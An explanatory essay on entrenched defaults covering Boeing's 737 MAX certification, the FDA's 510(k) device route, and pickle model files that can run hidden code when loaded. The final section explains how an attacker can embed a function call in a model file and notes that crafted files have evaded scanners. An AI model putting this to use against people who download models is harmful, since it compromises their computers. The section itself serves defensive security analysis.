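Until 2011, Boeing was planning a new aircraft to replace the 737. Airbus had announced the A320neo in December 2010, saying its engines would cut fuel use by up to 15 per cent. In the spring of 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.

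Airlines could put such an aircraft into service sooner if their 737 pilots needed little extra training. The FAA grades the training pilots need to switch between related models on a scale from A to E, with E the most demanding. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer without a simulator. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that Level B was a "design objective" of the program.

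Boeing also had a financial stake in avoiding simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on an average MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7 or 8 per cent of that.

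Pilots' existing training discouraged changes to the 737, much as typists' training had protected QWERTY, but the contract shifted part of the cost of switching to Boeing. The company would lose money if it added a feature that the FAA thought pilots needed to practice using, even if the feature made the aircraft safer.

In 2013, for instance, an engineer suggested a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed by computer to check the measured value. Boeing's 787 already had one. The House committee found that managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it could have jeopardized the goal of avoiding simulator training.

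### From larger engines to MCAS

The software involved in both crashes was Boeing's answer to a problem that the new engines had created:

1. The 737 sits low because, in 1967, passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines of the previous model, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches.
2. The MAX's engines were larger. To keep them off the ground, Boeing lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches and mounted the engines further forward and higher on the wings.
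3. This changed how the aircraft flew. With the nose already high, engine thrust could push it higher still and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test maneuver, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, although FAA rules require a smooth response.
4. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down.
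5. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer more at low speeds, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's stall requirements. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If the true angle was 5 degrees and a broken sensor reported 25, MCAS would push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. When the pilots raised the nose, MCAS would push it down again because the sensor still reported a dangerous angle. Software that compared the two sensors could have detected the disagreement and stopped acting on either, even though it could not have determined which was right.

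Boeing's safety case depended on the pilots to correct such a failure. If they recognized the problem in time, they could use two switches to cut the electric power to the stabilizer. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

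In 2015 a Boeing employee authorized to check designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Teal told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS used only one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

A cockpit message called AOA Disagree should at least have warned crews when the two sensors differed. A software error disabled it on every aircraft without an optional display, more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and kept delivering aircraft without telling customers.

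### What pilots were told

Most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. They wrote in the minutes that presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided what training the MAX would require, Boeing said in a press release that pilots of the older 737 NG would not need a simulator course to fly it. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

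The FAA provisionally approved Level B training that August and estimated that pilots could finish it in about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions the following year, Boeing's chief technical pilot argued against the sessions and persuaded one airline not to use them.

The evidence that the training goal influenced what pilots knew is strong, because much of it comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes. The committee's wider judgments on Boeing and the FAA are more open to dispute. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations.

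### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings. On the aircraft's next flight, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to use the cutoff switches. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

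The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as summarized by the House committee, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled with it and with other confusing warnings. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes into the flight, killing all 189 people on board. The investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's installation because the photographs showed a different aircraft.

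After the crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advisories that did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, when they asked about it. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Meanwhile, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS through Level A training, which requires only printed material.

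Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian investigators' interim report found that the aircraft had no known technical problems before the flight, and that its left sensor began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union, Canada and others had acted.

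Failings by the airlines and their crews, which some commentators blamed for the crashes, do not fully explain them. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. But three of the four pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the system that caused the trouble was missing from their manuals. Poor maintenance explains how the Lion Air aircraft came to have a bad sensor, but not why one bad sensor was enough to cause a crash.

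### How much the old certificate explains

The changed product rule did not exempt MCAS, which was new software. MCAS failed because of the single sensor, the assumptions about pilots and the missing analysis, and an entirely new aircraft could have had the same problems. The exception for crew alerts is a clearer case of an old default surviving, but its effect on the crashes is uncertain. Some experts think an EICAS might have reduced the pilots' confusion, but it would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

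A more general weakness was that the rule treated parts of the aircraft separately. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the MAX's certification in 2019. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product process, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems work together or how people respond to them. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the NG to the MAX.

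There is also a safety argument for keeping models alike. Many airlines operate several kinds of 737, so a pilot may fly an old one in the morning and a new one in the afternoon. If a warning looks or sounds different on the second aircraft, the pilot may follow the wrong habit in an emergency. Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to maintain "a common flight deck philosophy" across the 737 fleet. Adding an EICAS only to the MAX would have improved its warnings, but could have led pilots who also flew the NG to make new errors.

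This argument for commonality is reasonable for the warnings, which pilots can see and hear, but it does not justify leaving MCAS out of the manual. The two models looked similar to pilots but could behave differently, so experience on the NG did not prepare them for what MCAS would do. The benefit of commonality also has to outweigh the benefit of better warnings over the whole life of the fleet. Every aircraft delivered with the old system extends the time that mixed fleets remain a reason to keep it.

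### The 2020 act and the last two models

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had worked to avoid. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), the act added requirements to document safety assessments and to evaluate human factors, meaning how crews respond to an aircraft's systems.

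The act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew set priorities. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had their certificates, so the deadline mainly threatened the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were running late.

In December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the act became law, which covered both models. In return, it required a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX aircraft must have both features within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The compromise kept the MAX models alike by requiring small improvements to all of them instead of a full modern alerting system on the last two.

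The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after more than four years of delays (Slotnick, 2026, *FAA certifies smallest Boeing 737 MAX after years of delays*). It required updates to the plane's flight-control software and crew alerting (Centre for Aviation, 2026, *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7*). The first airline to receive the MAX 7 will be Southwest, whose contract had set a financial penalty for Boeing if pilots needed simulator training.

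The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, with an enhanced angle-of-attack system that Boeing plans to introduce across the MAX family. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 act, although Congress had exempted it from the alerting deadline. KJZZ reported in *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) that Boeing expects to begin deliveries in 2027 and has 1,555 orders to fill. Airlines have until October 2029 to retrofit the MAX aircraft they already fly.

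## Medical devices approved because they resemble older ones

In the United States, a company can sell most new moderate-risk medical devices once it shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. It usually does not have to run a new clinical trial. This route is called 510(k), after a section of US food and drug law. Congress created it in 1976 as a stopgap, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still relies on it. About 96 per cent of the AI devices the agency has authorized came through 510(k).

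### How a stopgap became the main route

Until 1976 the FDA did not generally review medical devices before they went on sale, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. That year's Medical Device Amendments divided devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, and Class II covers moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps. Class III covers high-risk devices and those the FDA has not yet classified. Congress wanted Class III devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data.

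The FDA first had to classify everything already on sale. The Institute of Medicine found that Congress intended 510(k) as a "short-term expedient" to help with this task. Under 510(k), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the older device it is compared with. It must also work in the same way or, if it works differently, raise no new kinds of safety questions and come with data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

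*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that a finding of equivalence means only that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. The predicate may have entered the market by comparison with a still older device, and so on back to products sold before 1976, many of which nobody had ever tested for safety.

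The law also let some Class III devices use 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. Nineteen types of Class III device, including hip implants in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, were still using the temporary route in December 2012.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

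One of these implants was the ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008, 86 days after DePuy applied, according to the database entry *K080991*. DePuy submitted no clinical data. The clearance record, as summarized by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the device as an extension of earlier ASR products.

Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL implant's ancestry through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves, over more than five decades. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from a professional society for regulatory staff, explains that three features of the ASR XL each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The researchers called this a "split predicate".

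The chain led back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely to need another operation than patients with other hips.

Devices can become much less safe over a long chain of approvals even if somebody checks every step. Suppose 3 in 100 patients with the first implant need another operation within five years, and a new design counts as equivalent if its rate is at most one percentage point higher than its predicate's, because a small study cannot detect a smaller difference. The tenth successor could then have a rate of 13 in 100.

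In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that the ASR XL's actual rate was about 13 per cent at five years. This was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received some type of ASR implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

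A clinical trial might have caught the problem fairly quickly. The researchers quoted by RAPS found that the ASR's higher failure rate was evident after nine months in Australian registry data. *Framing the failure of medical implants* includes a timeline showing that the Australian registry reported high failure rates for the ASR in 2007, the year before the FDA's decision.

The 510(k) route is only part of the explanation. Surgeons in Britain and Australia were also implanting ASR hips, under different rules. Premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial either, as Redberg acknowledged in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). The FDA did not begin requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

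### Why a recalled device can still be a predicate

A device stops being a valid predicate only if the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. Most companies with a faulty product recall it themselves before either happens, and once they have stopped selling it, the FDA has little practical reason to order its removal. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the law required his staff to accept these recalled products as predicates, as RAPS reported.

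A reasonable argument against disqualifying every recalled device is that a manufacturer may recall an implant because of a faulty batch or a labelling error, which a newer device with the same basic design would not share. The researchers therefore supported a public registry that would give the reason for each withdrawal. A 2012 law included provisions that could help the FDA close the loophole, but they were less direct than some advocates wanted, and the law did not create the registry.

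### AI devices and their predicates

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Most are for radiology, for example to measure organs or mark suspicious areas on a scan. In the latest breakdown by route, which covers devices authorized up to the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 came through 510(k) (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*).

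In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates, the older devices used as the basis for clearance, of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the AI devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In some chains of predicates in radiology and haematology, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001.

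A predicate without AI can still be a reasonable comparison. If older software measures the volume of the heart using fixed rules and newer software uses a trained model, a hospital can run both on the same scans and compare the results. The comparison is harder to justify when the task changes too, which Muehlematter and colleagues found happening often in radiology. For example, a program that displays scans could serve as the predicate for one that outlines organs, which could serve as the predicate for one that marks possible tumors, and eventually for one that decides which patients a doctor sees first. An error could then delay treatment instead of just producing a bad picture.

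More recent devices show a similar pattern. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. The sample covers only part of the year's total, which FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* puts at 253 based on a later version of the list. The 510(k) devices in the sample relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which had no AI.

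The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, so chains of AI devices can grow much faster than the ASR's did. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k). The other four had used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device that have no predicate. De Novo requires makers to show independently that a device is safe and effective, so they had rarely had to provide this evidence for the predicates.

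The evidence that manufacturers publish is often limited. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had reported a clinical performance study for about half of them by the time of authorization. For a quarter of the devices, the public documents stated that no such study had been done. Only 2 per cent of the studies were randomized trials.

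Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and published papers for 1,357 devices. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Requiring such studies is demanding for software that only measures an organ, which a company can reasonably test on stored scans, but more appropriate for software that influences who gets treated and how soon.

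### What recalls reveal

If weak evidence lets bad devices through, devices without clinical testing should be recalled more often than devices with it. Two studies have looked for this pattern, and both found some sign of it.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had at least one recall, with 182 recalls in total, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

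Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorized up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but the difference shrank once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. Both estimates are very uncertain. The estimated recall rate was 39 per cent higher when study information was missing, but the 95 per cent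 interval ran from 16 per cent lower to 252 per cent higher.

One reason for the difference may be hardware. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone. Another may be that the model shrank weak effects to avoid false findings from only 43 recalls. The two studies make it plausible that clinical testing reduces recalls, but they do not establish by how much. The recalls they counted also include some for faults that had nothing to do with AI. In an earlier group of devices, Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components.

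Recall rates can also miss harm. If a program fails to flag a tumor and the radiologist accepts the result, the patient may not find out for months, and perhaps nobody will connect the mistake with the software. The ASR's defects became obvious because national registries recorded repeat operations for each model of artificial hip. A low recall count is less reassuring when nobody tracks a product this way.

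### Should Congress replace 510(k)?

Defenders of the route can point out that most AI devices have never been recalled, and that patients get them sooner. In the 2024 sample, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear a 510(k) device and 372 days to authorize a De Novo one. Skipping a trial also saves manufacturers money, which matters most to small companies. If every modest improvement needed its own trial, companies might keep selling the old version.

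This defense works well when a device makes a small change to a predicate with a good record. It works less well for devices like the ASR XL, whose oldest predicates had failed, and for AI products whose task has changed along the chain of predicates. Faster review also gives companies a reason to present something new as familiar, much as Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) route, advised replacing it. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reported the committee's conclusion that 510(k) lacked the legal basis to be a reliable check on the safety and effectiveness of Class II devices and could not be turned into one. The committee wanted the FDA to develop a system combining review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. The FDA and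 the industry disagreed, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), and 510(k) remained in place.

A manufacturer has little reason to adopt a higher standard on its own. If one company spends two years and several million dollars proving that its software helps patients, a competitor can cite that software as its predicate and reach the market without a comparable trial. The first company may gain a better reputation, but it has also paid for evidence that helps its rival. Only Congress or the FDA can make both companies pay for such evidence.

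### Updates agreed in advance

Developers can improve an AI model by retraining it on new data, but a significant change normally requires another application to the FDA. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, a study of AI tools for detecting and diagnosing disease, suggests that such applications used to be uncommon. Among 69 devices authorized by June 2022, the study identified eight products that manufacturers had resubmitted with improvements. Other manufacturers may have made smaller changes that did not need a new application.

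The FDA lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a device in its first application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A plan for a program that detects strokes might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals if, on a fixed set of test scans, the new version finds at least as many strokes as the old one and raises no more false alarms.

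These plans make a weak first version easier to fix, because the manufacturer can release a better one without waiting several months for permission. They also make the first review more important, because they don't add evidence that the FDA didn't ask for. If the FDA accepts a poor test set at the start, the manufacturer can use it to approve its own updates for years.

The improvements also don't raise the standard for other companies. Under US law, a later device can use only the originally cleared version as its predicate, not a version updated under a plan. This prevents changes that the FDA has not individually reviewed from becoming the basis for new clearances. But a competitor then only has to match the original version, even if the one in hospitals is now much better. Both effects are probably small so far, because only 28 of the 168 devices in Almarie and colleagues' sample had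 a plan.

Generative AI may force a larger change. As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device that uses it, according to Mesko. In August the agency published a discussion paper that proposes testing such devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors, first assessing their knowledge and safe behavior and then looking at evidence from realistic clinical use. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the proposal does not commit the FDA to this approach. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If the FDA authorizes the first generative devices through De Novo, manufacturers of later ones will be able to cite them as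 predicates, so the evidence it requires for the first few could set the standard for many others.

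## Model files that can run code when opened

For years, developers shared most machine-learning models in a format called pickle, which can run hidden instructions on the computer of anyone who opens the file. They used pickle because it was convenient and kept it because their programs and stored models depended on it, though no law or certificate required it. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts millions of models, released a safer format in 2022. In January 2025, PyTorch, the main software library for building models, began to block most hidden instructions in pickle files by default.

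### How a model file can contain instructions

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a developer shares by saving them to a file. Most machine-learning code is written in Python, whose built-in pickle module can save almost anything a program has in memory. Pickle records the steps for rebuilding an object, and the program that opens the file carries out those steps.

For a tiny model with two weights, the steps might be to make an empty list, add 0.2, add 0.7, and pass the list to a function that builds the model. The last step is dangerous because the file specifies which function to call. An attacker can add a step that calls a function for deleting files or sending passwords to another computer. That function runs during loading, before the user has used the model. The other steps can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

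Attackers have used this method. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of models on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Almost all the malicious models found there were pickle files.

### Two decades of warnings

Python's developers knew about the danger long before anyone shared models this way. *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual, advised against opening pickled data of dubious origin and warned that Python's own module for web cookies did so by default. In November 2001 the developer Jeremy Hylton wrote in *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, a discussion on Python's bug tracker, that as far as he could tell, pickle had never been designed to load untrusted data securely.

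Python 2.2 had a safety check for opening pickled data, which refused to call certain functions unless someone had marked them as safe. The next version removed it. Van Rossum and Peters argued in *PEP 307* (2003) that the check gave "a false sense of security", because nobody had audited it and known bugs made it easy to get around. They replaced it with a warning not to open pickled data from an untrusted source. A few weeks earlier, in *new features for 2.3?* (2003), van Rossum, Python's creator, had called opening such data "insane".

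This decision was defensible when programmers mostly used pickle for their own data. A scientist who saves a calculation and reopens it later has no attacker to worry about. But the warning made each user responsible for safety, and it became less effective once people began downloading models from strangers. In 2023 EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* observed that security specialists knew the problem well but much of the machine-learning community did not.

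Pickle came with Python, and PyTorch's standard save function used it, so most developers never chose a format. Even people who knew the risk had reasons to keep using it. In *Advanced Pickle Security*, a conference talk, lvh said that many users had good reasons for using pickle and that telling them to stop was not very helpful. Each saved model also became another file that later software had to be able to open. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80 per cent of openly available models used pickle in 2023.

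### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a short description of its contents, including the name and size of each table of weights, and then gives the numbers. It cannot name a function to run, so a program that reads it only has to copy numbers into memory.

The format is less flexible as a result. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) point out that the format does not store a model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The user's software has to get that from somewhere else.

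Formats other than pickle existed before 2022, but several could also run code, and Hugging Face judged that none met all its requirements. It is therefore hard to call pickle an entrenched default for the whole period since 2001. The case is much stronger from late 2022, when a replacement that could hold most models' weights was available.

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI then hired the security firm Trail of Bits to check the new format. Trail of Bits lists the audit as two weeks of work (*SafeTensors*, 2023). Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues delivered the report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, in May 2023. According to EleutherAI, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find that missing checks allowed someone to make a file that was valid in two formats at once, and the developers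 fixed this. Two weeks is short for an audit, but the format is simple and has much less to check than pickle.

The three organizations planned to make safetensors the default in stages. Hugging Face's transformers library would first load the safetensors file when a model had one, then install the safetensors software automatically, and only later save new models in the format. By then, enough users would be able to open the new files. This order reduced the problem in Farrell and Saloner's model, where a firm that switches alone loses compatibility.

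### Converting the old models

Hugging Face also built a free conversion tool. Anyone could enter the address of a public model, and the tool would make a safetensors copy. It would then propose adding the copy to the model's repository, the online folder that holds its files, and the owner only had to accept.

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7 per cent of these came from the conversion tool. After converting, 98.7 per cent of the repositories kept their old PyTorch files. This let people with older software keep using the models, but it also left the unsafe version available for download.

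Most owners ignored the tool's proposals. Across about 35,000 repositories, 83.5 per cent were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9 per cent. Some owners worried that the converted model would behave differently, and a few reported files that failed to load. But the acceptance rate rose from 12.7 per cent in 2023 to 30.6 per cent in 2024.

The tool was itself vulnerable because it had to open a pickle file to convert it. In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to hijack the conversion service.

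### PyTorch changes its default

PyTorch took a little over two years to change what its load function does by default:

1. Version 1.13, which PyTorch released on 28 October 2022, introduced an option called "weights_only". It allows only the functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers and a few other basic types. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, the record of the change, shows that developers left the option off by default.
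2. Version 2.4, which PyTorch released on 24 July 2024, displayed a warning to anyone who loaded a file without choosing a setting. The text, in *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)*, explained that a malicious file could run code and that the default would change.
3. Version 2.6, which PyTorch released on 29 January 2025, turned the option on by default. PyTorch described the change as both an important security improvement and a break with backward compatibility.

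PyTorch maintainer mikaylagawarecki explained the decision in a forum post, *BC-Breaking Change*. The post cited an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who reportedly sabotaged large training runs, partly by hiding code in saved models. If that account is right, a rule against opening files from strangers would not have helped, because the files came from a colleague.

The new default stopped some old files from loading. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 of them (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe.

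Turning the protection off is easier. The text-processing library flair does this in its loading function, because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025), a patch for text-to-speech software, did the same to keep it working with PyTorch 2.6. People who use such programs may never see the setting. Maintainers get complaints about broken models if they leave the protection on, but if they turn it off, the people harmed are those who open a malicious file.

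The restricted loader also had a serious flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with the option on, and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Version 2.6 fixed it, so the flaw affected careful users who had turned the option on in earlier versions but not people who relied on the new default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a second flaw, which could corrupt memory and potentially let an attacker run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.

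These flaws partly support van Rossum and Peters' argument against safety checks that nobody has thoroughly tested. Still, it is harder for an attacker to find a rare bug than to name a function in the file. Safetensors avoids more of the problem because its files contain no instructions to restrict.

### How many models still use pickle

The two best recent counts both cover popular repositories on Hugging Face, but they measure different things:

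| Count | Repositories included | Share with pickle files |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | 16,661 of any age, with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026, with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% |

The second count, from *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes only new repositories, while the first also includes old ones, many of which kept their pickle files after adding safer files. The two counts therefore don't show that pickle's share fell from 45 to 9 per cent in about a year. The 9.3 per cent is better evidence of what developers now choose when they publish a model, but it still represents 929 repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

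Download figures overstate the problem. In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, four times as many as two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many users' software would have picked the safer file automatically. The people most clearly at risk were those using repositories with only pickle files, which had more than 400 million downloads a month.

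### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans pickle files and displays a warning if one looks suspicious. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, and typically compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous or safe ones. Neither kind of list works very well, because a list of dangerous functions misses any that nobody thought to include, while a list of safe ones leads to warnings about harmless models that call unusual functions.

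Kellas and colleagues built two test models that got past two leading scanners. Scanners can also fail because they read files differently from PyTorch, and so never examine some of the instructions it would carry out.

False alarms are common too. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. About a third of the recent pickle files with a scan result on the site carried a "caution" label. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them, including the occasional correct one.

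Better scanners are possible. Qin and colleagues' tool caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged only 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. But they assembled the test themselves, and attackers have not had time to adapt to the tool.

### Why this default moved

Two organizations could change the default for most users, whereas the export ciphers stayed on the web until thousands of separate server operators removed them. PyTorch's developers could protect everyone who upgraded by changing one setting, and Hugging Face could decide which file its software would open first. Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to act, since its business depends on people feeling safe downloading models from its site.

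Developers could also switch at different times because a repository can hold both formats. Its owner could add safetensors without losing users who still needed pickle. Conversion took little work because it mostly meant copying the same numbers into a new file.

Safetensors also loaded models faster, by about 100 times on an ordinary processor according to EleutherAI's post. This gave people who did not care about security a reason to switch. Casey and colleagues quote one developer who said that the point of using it was speed more than precaution.

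Rapid growth also helped. Casey and colleagues counted 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024, and *PickleFuzzer* put the number of models at 2.7 million in April 2026. If the two counts are comparable and owners deleted few models, nearly two-thirds of the later total was less than two years old. New models could start out in the safer format, so the old ones mattered less each year even if nobody converted them.

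No study has separated these causes, but most owners did nothing when someone offered them a converted file, which suggests that an easy, safer option was not enough by itself. Changing the software's defaults probably had a larger effect.

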